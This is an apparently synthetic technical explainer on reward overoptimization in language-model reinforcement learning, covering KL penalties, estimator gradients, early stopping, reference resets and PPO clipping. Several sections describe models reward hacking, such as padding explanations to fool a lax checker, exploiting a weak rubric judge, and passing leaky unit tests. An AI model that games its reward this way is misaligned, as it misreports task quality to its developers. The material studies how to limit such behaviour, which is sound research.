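# KL penalties, clipping, early stopping and reference resets as limits on reward overoptimization

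## How training on an imperfect reward goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and changes to score higher. The score is nearly always an imperfect measure of what the developers want. Training on it usually improves the model at first, but if training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the model gets worse at its job. This failure is called reward overoptimization.

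Developers of language models have four common ways to limit reward overoptimization: a KL penalty, clipping, early stopping, and resets of the reference model. All four restrict how far training moves a model from its starting point, but whether they can be treated as one method with several settings depends on details of the training process.

### The training loop

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one according to those probabilities. Researchers call the model a *policy*, which here means this probability distribution, and training changes the probabilities.

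In each round of training, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and a scoring procedure gives each response a number. An update to the policy's parameters then makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable. The next round starts from the updated policy, so responses late in training can look quite different from those at the start.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an influential early version of this loop, run at OpenAI. The researchers started with a model that had learned to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labelers compared pairs of summaries, and a second model learned to predict which one a person would prefer. Its prediction served as the score. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on this score to the human reference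 summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Training maximizes a score called the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is what the developers want, and usually nobody can compute it. In synthetic experiments, a stronger "gold" reward model stands in for it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), groups proxies by where the score comes from.

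A learned reward model, like the one for Reddit summaries, is trained on many human comparisons and gives each response a single score. It can learn to reward whatever tended to win those comparisons, including an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. An AI judge is a language model that grades responses, often against a written rubric, and it has its own blind spots. A programmed test, such as a set of unit tests for code or a checker for mathematical answers, covers only what its author thought to check. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit which found that 25 to 28.5% of the tasks it examined in two public coding benchmarks accept at least one wrong solution.

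*Reward hacking* means earning proxy reward by exploiting a flaw of this kind instead of doing the intended task.

### The overoptimization curve

The proxy reward rises throughout training. The true reward rises with it for a while, peaks, and then falls. *Overoptimization* is the part of training after the peak, when the proxy reward is still rising but the true reward is falling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of this pattern, using a gold reward model in place of people.

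Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same pattern with human labelers. They optimized policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Heavier optimization made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

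Overoptimization can also occur when an AI judge provides the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers against rubrics. The judge's score rose until almost the end of the run, but performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200. By step 450, the model had lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench. When a stronger judge graded the answers, HealthBench performance was still improving at the last checkpoint. A common mistake for both judges was counting a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part, but the weaker judge made such mistakes far more often.

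The clearest example for programmed checkers is artificial. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that determined the decision. The rules are code and the possible requests are finite, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The researchers then trained on a laxer checker, which tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision and did not penalize extra features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three determined the decision. After 150 steps, the proxy reward was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward for the same number of steps raised it to 0.871 on average.

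Overoptimization differs from overfitting, though the graphs look alike. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book on training from human feedback, that in overfitting one metric improves on the training examples and worsens on new ones. An overoptimized model can score just as well on new prompts as on old ones, but the metric doesn't accurately measure the quality of its responses.

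True reward does not always rise and then fall as optimization continues. Zhang trained small coding models for 400 steps on a leaky set of about three unit tests per task, and trained matching models on about a hundred. The leak inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and roughly half of the wrongly rewarded programs in the main experiment had real bugs. Yet on held-out tasks the models trained with the stricter tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Larger models or longer runs might behave differently. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions true reward can follow any of four paths as optimization gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or decline from the start. Their proof covers methods that sample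 several responses and select among them by score, without training, so it applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

### Why the true reward falls

A proxy can be wrong without doing any harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the responses are still ranked correctly, so selecting the top-scoring one never favors a worse response. Random error does more harm, though under simple assumptions it does not make true reward peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, optimization partly selects responses whose noise happens to be high. True reward therefore keeps growing, but more slowly than proxy reward.

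The quality of responses falls only if the proxy's error gets worse in the direction training pushes the policy. The usual explanation is that people fitted or checked the proxy on responses from the initial model or similar models, and training moves the policy away from those responses. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model learns that length is good. The policy then produces increasingly long answers, well beyond the lengths in the data, and at some point the extra words stop helping while the score keeps rising.

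*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, and shows that the correlation can break once training optimizes the proxy. In one example, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers in a traffic simulator. The designer wants short commutes and rewards high average speed. The two go together in ordinary driving, but optimizing for speed breaks the correlation and makes commutes worse. The paper reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where true reward ends up below that of the base policy. The padded explanations meet this definition, with the starting model as the base policy, but the medical model does not, because it kept three quarters of its HealthBench gain.

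The medical experiment also shows that checking a judge on the initial model's responses can mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues found that on responses from the untrained policy, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of the medical rubric items. But among the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied during training, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% early on to 65% later.

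Overoptimization probably does not come only from moving away from the initial model. In Zhang's experiment, samples from the untrained models already included the wrong programs that earned reward. Limiting the distance from the initial model can do little about a flaw that this model already triggers often.

### Measuring distance with KL divergence

Talk of a policy "moving away" calls for a measure of distance. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, it is

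KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ],

where the sum runs over all responses y. In words: take the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become, and average over the responses that the trained policy gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.

Suppose there are only two possible responses, a concise one and a padded one. The reference gives the padded response 10% of the time and the trained policy gives it 50% of the time. Then

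KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats.

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and never negative. It does not depend on the quality of the responses, so the same shift would still have been 0.51 nats if the second response had been excellent instead of padded.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and swapping them in the example gives 0.37 nats. The KL penalty uses the direction calculated above, from the trained policy to the reference, and "KL divergence" means that direction here unless otherwise stated. Divergence in this direction grows without limit if the trained policy puts non-negligible probability on responses that the reference almost never gives. Some methods for limiting single updates use the reverse direction.

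The acceptable amount of divergence depends on the proxy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe a fixed KL budget as the consensus remedy for overoptimization and ask how large it should be. In their simplified model, the appropriate budget grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats more. Their experiments select or reweight responses from a fixed model, so they do not test the rule in reinforcement learning.

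### Four ways to limit drift

*Drift* is a looser word for how far the policy has moved from the initial model, however that is measured. The methods that limit drift differ in which model they measure distance from and in whether they change the training gradient (the direction in which each update moves the parameters) or only end training.

**KL penalty.** Training maximizes the proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy. β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of divergence, so at β = 0.1 the shift toward padding in the example incurs a penalty of about 0.05 units of reward. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty partly to keep the policy's summaries close to those the reward model was trained on, and partly to stop the policy from producing only one kind of output.

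**Clipping.** *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses clipping to approximate a trust region, a limit on how far one update may move the policy from the version that generated the current batch. Once an update has made a well-rewarded choice more than, say, 20% more likely than it was under that earlier version, the sample stops contributing gradient. The same happens once a poorly rewarded choice has become more than 20% less likely. The updated policy generates the next batch, and the limit is then measured from that policy, so many small updates can add up to a large drift.

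With **early stopping**, developers end training before the proxy reward reaches its maximum, or return to an earlier checkpoint. They don't have to measure how far the model has moved from the reference model, though they can use KL divergence to decide when to stop. They do need evidence other than the proxy reward that the model's actual performance has peaked, as HealthBench provided for the medical model.

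A **reference reset** replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy at intervals during training. This sets the divergence to zero, and the penalty then applies only to movement since the reset. Unlike the other methods in this list, a reset therefore loosens the constraint that keeps the policy near the initial model.

| Method | Starting point for distance | Effect on training |
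|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A fixed reference, usually the initial model | Changes the gradient |
| Clipping | The policy that generated the current batch | Changes the gradient |
| Early stopping | None needed | Ends training |
| Reference reset | A reference that moves to the current policy at each reset | Changes the gradient, through the KL penalty |

Developers often combine these limits. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the usual setup for training on human feedback with both a KL penalty and clipping in the same loop. Using both suggests that they serve different purposes, though one might be redundant.

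### Three senses of "interchangeable"

Calling two of these methods interchangeable could mean that they lead to the same final policy, which is a very demanding mathematical claim. For example, for every value of the KL coefficient β, there would have to be a stopping time at which the early-stopped policy gives each response the same probability as the KL-penalized policy does.

A weaker claim is that the methods give the same true reward at equal KL divergence, even if the resulting policies differ in detail. Experiments can test this, and experts disagree about it. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably increase true reward at a given divergence and acted much like early stopping, though they warned that the result could be sensitive to training settings. Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given divergence.

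Finally, the methods may differ in what they require of the team running the training. A KL penalty requires the team to choose β and a reference policy worth staying close to. Early stopping requires them to keep measuring quality during training by a standard other than the proxy reward. A team may be able to meet only one of these requirements, so the choice of method can matter even when both would produce identical policies.

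## The KL penalty: charging for distance from a fixed model

For a prompt x, training with a KL penalty maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the proxy reward for response y and E is the average over the responses that the policy gives. Training then averages J over prompts.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this objective to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They rescaled the reward model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's responses, so β = 0.1 subtracted a tenth of a standard deviation of reward per nat of KL divergence. They also used the penalty to define part of the task. Labelers judged only whether a story continuation was cheerful, or vividly descriptive, and the penalty had to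 keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Deriving the optimal policy

Suppose training could reach any distribution over responses. For a single prompt, which can then drop out of the notation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) × { r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] }.

Because r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), both terms fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) × ln{ π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }.

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the square brackets do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives a proper probability distribution,

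π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, so training can only affect the last term. The KL divergence in that term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*. With the prompt restored, this is π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Lambert derives the formula the same way in *Regularization*, using Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the formula holds for whole trajectories, in which an agent takes many steps, as well as for single replies.

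### How a reward difference changes the odds

Z cancels when the formula compares two responses, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp{ [r(a) − r(b)] / β }.

Under the optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective, the odds of one response over another are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(d/β), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's.

The reference in the earlier example gives a padded response 10% of the time and a concise one 90% of the time. If the proxy scores the padded response 0.22 higher, then at β = 0.1 the odds of padding rise by a factor of about 9, and the optimal policy pads half of its responses. It pads 25% of them at β = 0.2 and 90% at β = 0.05.

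The calculation is the same whether the padded response is really better or the reward model has mistakenly learned to give longer responses higher scores.

The exponential also means that rarity under the reference gives limited protection. A one-in-a-million response becomes as likely as one that the reference gives almost every time if its reward is higher by 13.8 × β, or about 1.4 units at β = 0.1. Ordinary scoring errors may be smaller than that, but proxies with occasional enormous errors can exceed it, as "When a small KL divergence hides a large failure" explains.

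### The reference policy as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the optimal policy π* as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the evidence about each response. When β is large, the evidence is weak and π* stays close to the reference policy.

Without a penalty, the optimal policy would give only the highest-scoring response to each prompt, or several if they tied. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite earlier reports of lost fluency and diversity in translation, summarization and code generation. Collapse would happen even with a perfect reward, so the penalty does more than limit the effect of errors in the proxy.

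The Bayesian view also separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and training can fail at either. Overoptimization is mainly a problem with the target. If the proxy reward is false evidence, the posterior is a bad target, and better optimization can bring the policy closer to it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

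### A price and a limit

Instead of charging for divergence, developers could forbid it beyond some amount K: maximize E[r] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K. The method of Lagrange multipliers connects the two problems. It replaces the limit with a charge for exceeding it,

E[r] − β × [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − K].

The term βK is constant, so for a given β this expression has the same maximizer as the penalized objective. Every limit that binds has a matching β, equal to the extra reward the policy could earn per additional nat if K rose slightly. In the padding example, a limit of 0.51 nats and a penalty of β = 0.1 select the same policy. A limit above 2.3 nats would never bind, because even a policy that always pads is only 2.3 nats from the reference.

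The β that matches a given hard limit depends on the reward function. Suppose the proxy's preference for padding doubles to 0.44. With β still at 0.1, the optimal policy pads 90% of the time and its divergence rises from 0.51 to 1.76 nats. Under the hard limit, the divergence would stay at 0.51 nats, and the matching β would be 0.2. A fixed β therefore lets the policy move further when the proxy's preferences are stronger, even if those preferences are mistaken.

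Differences in reward scale also make the KL coefficient hard to choose in practice. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives a reward from how training changed a teacher model's probabilities, and the scale of that reward varies from teacher to teacher. No coefficient chosen in advance can suit every pair of teacher and student, so the method adjusts it during training.

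Limiting the average KL divergence across prompts corresponds to using a single β. The policy can still move far from the reference model on some prompts and hardly at all on others. Keeping the divergence on every prompt within the same limit would generally require a different β for each prompt.

### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

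e = (KL − target) / target, restricted to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 12, then e = 0.2 and β rises by 2%. That is the largest change allowed in one step, so doubling β takes at least 35 steps. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text.

A hard limit lets a policy stay anywhere inside it, but this controller keeps lowering β while the divergence is below target, which encourages the policy to move further from the fixed model. If the target lies beyond the peak in true reward, the controller will push training past the peak.

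An adaptive β can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run with adaptive β in which the policy had moved so far from the fixed model that the penalty came to dominate the reward, and the reward began to drop partway through training.

The alternative is to pick a constant β by trial. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports poor human ratings at both β = 0 and β = 2, with the best values around 0.01 to 0.02.

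Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that practitioners have since gone back to a small fixed β, or to no KL penalty at all in many runs that use programmed checks. The developers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 left out the penalty. Lambert and colleagues tried a small one when training agents to work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β = 0 in their final recipe. Lambert's explanation is that programmed checks are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. That is plausible for a good checker, but the lax checker for access-rule explanations led to overoptimization within 150 steps.

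### Estimating the penalty from samples

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training code estimates the divergence from responses sampled from the policy. For each response, the code adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens under the policy and subtracts the same sum under the reference model. The difference, ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], is the k1 estimator. Two alternatives, k2 and k3, combine the same two probabilities differently. The table applies all three to the policy that pads half the time.

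| Estimator | Formula | Concise response | Padded response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln(π/π_ref) | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| k2 | ½ [ln(π/π_ref)]² | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| k3 | π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref) | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The true divergence is 0.51 nats, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is not. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that k1 can be negative for individual tokens, while k3 never is. k3 also usually varies less from sample to sample, so it looks like the best choice. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, uses k3.

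But training follows the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate may not have a good gradient. The gradient depends on where the estimate enters the calculation. PPO implementations usually subtract β times the estimate from each response's proxy reward and treat the estimate as a fixed number ("k1 in reward"). GRPO instead adds the estimate to the training loss as a separate term and differentiates through it ("k3 as loss").

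### Which versions have the right gradient

Differentiating the true divergence, Σ π ln(π/π_ref), gives

Σ ∇π(y) × { ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1 }.

Since ∇π = π ∇ln π, this is the average, over sampled responses, of {ln[π/π_ref] + 1} × ∇ln π. The "+1" contributes nothing, because the average of ∇ln π is Σ ∇π, which is zero since the probabilities always sum to 1. The correct gradient is therefore the average of ln(π/π_ref) × ∇ln π. Training subtracts β times this gradient, which makes a response less likely if the policy gives it more often than the reference does.

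The common implementations use these multipliers:

- k1 in reward uses ln(π/π_ref), which is correct.
- k2 as loss also uses ln(π/π_ref), because the derivative of ½u² is u times the derivative of u.
- k1 as loss uses 1 for every response. Its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise and no restraint.
- k3 as loss uses 1 − π_ref/π, which is close to ln(π/π_ref) only when the two probabilities are nearly equal.

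*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that "k1 in reward" and "k2 as loss" are equivalent. The proof assumes on-policy training and treats a whole response as a single choice.

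The error in "k3 as loss" depends on the direction in which the policy has moved from the reference. When a response is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, the correct multiplier is 4.6, but k3's is 0.99. When it is a hundredth as likely, the correct multiplier is −4.6 and k3's is −99. So k3 restrains the policy only weakly when a response that was rare under the reference becomes common, as happens when the policy learns a new exploit. It can also cause very large updates when a response that is common under the reference becomes very rare under the policy.

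Tang and Munos explain the pattern: on average, "k3 as loss" follows the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. Its optimum is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / [λ − r(y)],

with λ set so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the padding example, with β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.22, this policy pads 62% of the time instead of 50%, and its divergence is 0.80 nats instead of 0.51.

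### The same β can restrain two runs differently

Liu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using β = 0.5 throughout. Runs with "k1 as loss" closely resembled runs with no penalty, although the larger model drifted further from the reference late in training. "k2 as loss" kept both models closer to the reference than "k3 as loss" did.

Models that stayed closer to the fixed model did not score higher on mathematics benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 19.0 before training to 41.4 without a penalty, 31.4 with k3 and 29.6 with k2. The reward came largely from a program that checked the answers, so there may have been little overoptimization for the penalty to prevent.

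*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favorable result for the correct gradient. It compares "k1 in reward" with "k3 as loss" on two models, also trained on mathematics. With k1 in the reward and β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored on average 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college science questions, which were outside the training subject. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% and 4%. Putting k3 in the reward, which badly biases the gradient, made training partly or completely collapse at every β tested.

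It is not clear why Shah and colleagues saw a benefit where Liu and colleagues saw a slight disadvantage. This may be because "k2 as loss" and "k1 in reward" match only under the theorem's assumptions, which real code often violates. Language models choose one token at a time, and an early token can lead to text on which the policy and reference disagree sharply. Tang and Munos show that a loss which differentiates each token's estimate separately misses this effect and so gives only part of the correct gradient. Neither comparison settles which version better limits overoptimization, because both used checkable mathematics answers rather than a flawed proxy.

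The choice between "k3 as loss" and the correct gradient may hardly matter at small divergences, where the two directions of KL divergence are nearly equal. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, both methods earned about the same reward at any given divergence. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the initial divergence was large, and the correct gradient steadily reduced it while k3 made little progress.

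Reusing data adds another source of bias. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch, so later updates use samples from an older version of the policy. Weighting each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one corrects for this, but GRPO code commonly leaves this weight out of the KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, adds the weight to k3 before differentiating, which makes the gradient unbiased, and attributes more stable training to the change. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes another unbiased gradient, based on the divergence over all possible next tokens instead of only the sampled one.

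*What Broke & Why* (2026), a review of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, finds the uncorrected version's bias in nearly every GRPO implementation. It recommends that developers report which estimator they used and where they applied it. Without those details, a published β does not show how strongly a run was tied to its reference model.

### Errors within reach of the reference

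KL divergence does not measure response quality, so even a correctly implemented penalty is as large for a new exploit as for an equally unusual improvement. The penalty is small for an exploit that the reference model already produces often.

The summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues show how this can happen. They trained GPT-2 with a KL penalty on 60,000 human comparisons. The resulting models copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in their summaries of news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that many labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. The original model already copied some of the time,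 so training only had to make copying more frequent. Most of the copied summaries were accurate, but the researchers concluded that the labelers were not measuring the quality they had wanted the model to learn.

### Runs that stop short of the optimum

The formula for π* describes a fully converged run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise notes that training approaches the Bayesian interpretation only as it converges. A neural network may also be unable to represent π* exactly.

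Ziegler and colleagues measured the reward gap between the trained policy and the optimal one in an experiment with a sentiment classifier as the known reward. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, as in their main experiments, the policy still earned significantly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence. Much longer training closed most of the gap. The policy that a given β produces therefore also depends on how long training runs, which is one reason a KL penalty and early stopping can have overlapping effects.

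## Clipping and trust regions: limiting each update

Trust regions and clipping, unlike a KL penalty, limit the policy's distance from the policy that generated the current batch. They address the problem that a batch of responses gives reliable information only about policies similar to the one that produced it, which is a separate problem from overoptimization.

Here, an "update" means all the gradient steps on one batch taken together, which turn the policy that generated that batch into the one that generates the next batch.

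### TRPO's constraint

Training needs to predict how a changed policy would perform, using only samples from the old one. The usual prediction reweights the old samples:

L(π) = E_old[ρ × A], where ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s).

For a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next token. The advantage A is how much better that token turned out than the old policy's average from the same point. The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. L correctly predicts the gain in expected reward when the policy changes very little. It becomes inaccurate for larger changes because the new policy produces texts that the old one seldom produced, while L still averages over the old policy's texts.

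Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a bound on this error. Leaving scaling factors aside, they proved that

J(π) ≥ J(π_old) + L(π) − C × max KL(π_old ‖ π),

where J is expected reward, C is a constant and the maximum runs over all situations the policy might face. When the policy has not changed, the right-hand side equals J(π_old). Any policy that makes the right-hand side larger must therefore be a real improvement. But the C from the proof is so large that it permits only very small steps. The practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximizes L(π) subject to

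average KL(π_old ‖ π) ≤ δ,

with the average taken over situations in the batch, since nobody can check every possible one. The divergence runs from the old policy to the new one, which is the opposite direction from the KL penalty.

The guarantee is weak for language models. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the original constant becomes infinite when training doesn't discount later rewards, as is normal for language models. They derive a replacement whose error term is 2ξT(T − 1)D², where ξ is the largest possible reward, T is the response length in tokens, and D is the largest total variation distance (the share of probability that moves) at any token. For 1,000-token responses and rewards of at most 1, the error term stays below 0.1 only if no next-token distribution shifts by more than about 0.0002. They also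 prove a bound based on average shifts, which is tighter for long responses.

All these bounds guarantee improvement in the reward that training maximizes, which is the proxy reward. A perfectly enforced trust region would make the proxy reward rise with every update, even after the true reward has peaked.

### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO's constraint is expensive to enforce on large models. PPO replaces it with a change to the objective. For each sampled token, training maximizes

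min{ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A },

averaged over the batch. The first term is TRPO's prediction. In the second term, the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. With the common choice ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The minimum then picks the less optimistic of the two terms, which gives four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the objective | Effect of this token on the gradient |
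|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.2 or less | ρA | Makes the token more likely |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 1.2A | None |
| Negative | 0.8 or more | ρA | Makes the token less likely |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0.8A | None |

The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose a token with a positive advantage has become half as likely, as a side effect of steps that favored other tokens. The clipped term is 0.8A and does not change with ρ, so on its own it would provide no gradient to correct the mistake. The minimum selects the unclipped term, 0.5A, because it is smaller, and that term does provide a gradient. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method performed extremely badly without the minimum.

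In the original PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training with no limit averaged −0.39. A KL penalty averaged 0.72 with a fixed coefficient and 0.74 with one that doubled or halved whenever the divergence moved too far from a target. The penalty measured distance from the previous policy, so it acted as a soft trust region and did not directly limit how far the policy moved from the initial model.

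### With one gradient step per batch, clipping is inactive

At the first gradient step on a batch, the current policy is still the one that generated the batch, so every ratio is 1 and nothing gets clipped. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) note in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that this step is therefore identical to a step on the unclipped objective. If training takes only one step per batch, clipping has no effect, whatever the value of ε.

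Whether clipping is active depends on details that papers often leave out. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) describes a difference between two popular training libraries, verl and TRL. verl can split a batch into smaller pieces and take a step on each, so some tokens get clipped even when training uses every response only once. TRL doesn't take these partial steps, so it clips only when training makes repeated passes over the batch. The same ε can therefore limit updates in verl but have no effect in TRL. This difference is relevant to Gao and colleagues' remark that PPO may itself restrain a policy, which is discussed in "Experiments that compare the methods directly".

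As an exception, numerical error can cause clipping to remove a token's gradient even when the policy has not changed. Large training systems often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Qi and colleagues found that, in a 30-billion-parameter model, the ratio between the two probabilities was highly volatile for low-probability tokens.

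### Why clipping does not enforce its own limit

Clipping removes a token's gradient once its ratio has passed the limit, but it doesn't pull the ratio back. Lian (2025) explains in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* that the objective is flat beyond the limit, so a policy far outside the range scores as well as one at its edge.

A clipped ratio can still move further outside the clipping range. All tokens share the same parameters, so a step that raises one token's probability often raises those of similar tokens too, and optimizers with momentum keep moving partly in the direction of earlier steps. Wang and colleagues proved that a clipped ratio moves further out after a sufficiently small step whenever the gradient from the whole batch points in that direction. Across a million samples from robot-control tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time,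 depending on the task. Ratios above 4 occurred on almost all tasks, although the nominal limit was 1.2.

A single step can also overshoot before clipping takes effect. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) built a one-dimensional task in which actions within a narrow interval earned a reliable reward and all others returned noise. The policy found the interval and narrowed in on it, but after about ten iterations it drifted out and then sampled almost no actions that could guide it back.

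Engstrom and colleagues reached a more moderate conclusion. On a simulated walking humanoid, the largest ratios consistently exceeded PPO's limit, yet in well-tuned runs the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed within the bound they used for TRPO. The divergence peaked halfway through training and then fell when PPO included implementation details such as reward scaling and a decaying learning rate, but it kept rising without them. So PPO can keep its updates small on average, but clipping alone doesn't explain why.

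PPO's clipping test is also a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. Total variation distance is half the average of |ρ − 1| over all tokens the old policy might choose, but PPO checks |ρ − 1| only for the token it sampled. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains the first. If the first stays at 0.5 while the second falls to zero and the third rises to 0.5, the sampled ratio is 1, but TRPO's divergence, from the old policy to the new one, is infinite. Wang and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever there are at least three options, and *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) repeats the point in its review of work on clipping.

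Vocabularies of a hundred thousand tokens make the mismatch worse. Qi and colleagues compare two changes:

- A rare token rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. Its ratio is 100, so PPO clips it, but only about 0.001 of the probability has moved.
- A common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.81, which is inside the range, but 0.19 of the probability has moved.

PPO permits a change almost 200 times as large as the one it clips. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the same flaw as a rule, with the permitted change proportional to the old probability. At ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.08 can gain at most 0.016 per update. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit has no effect, because a 20% increase would take its probability above 1.

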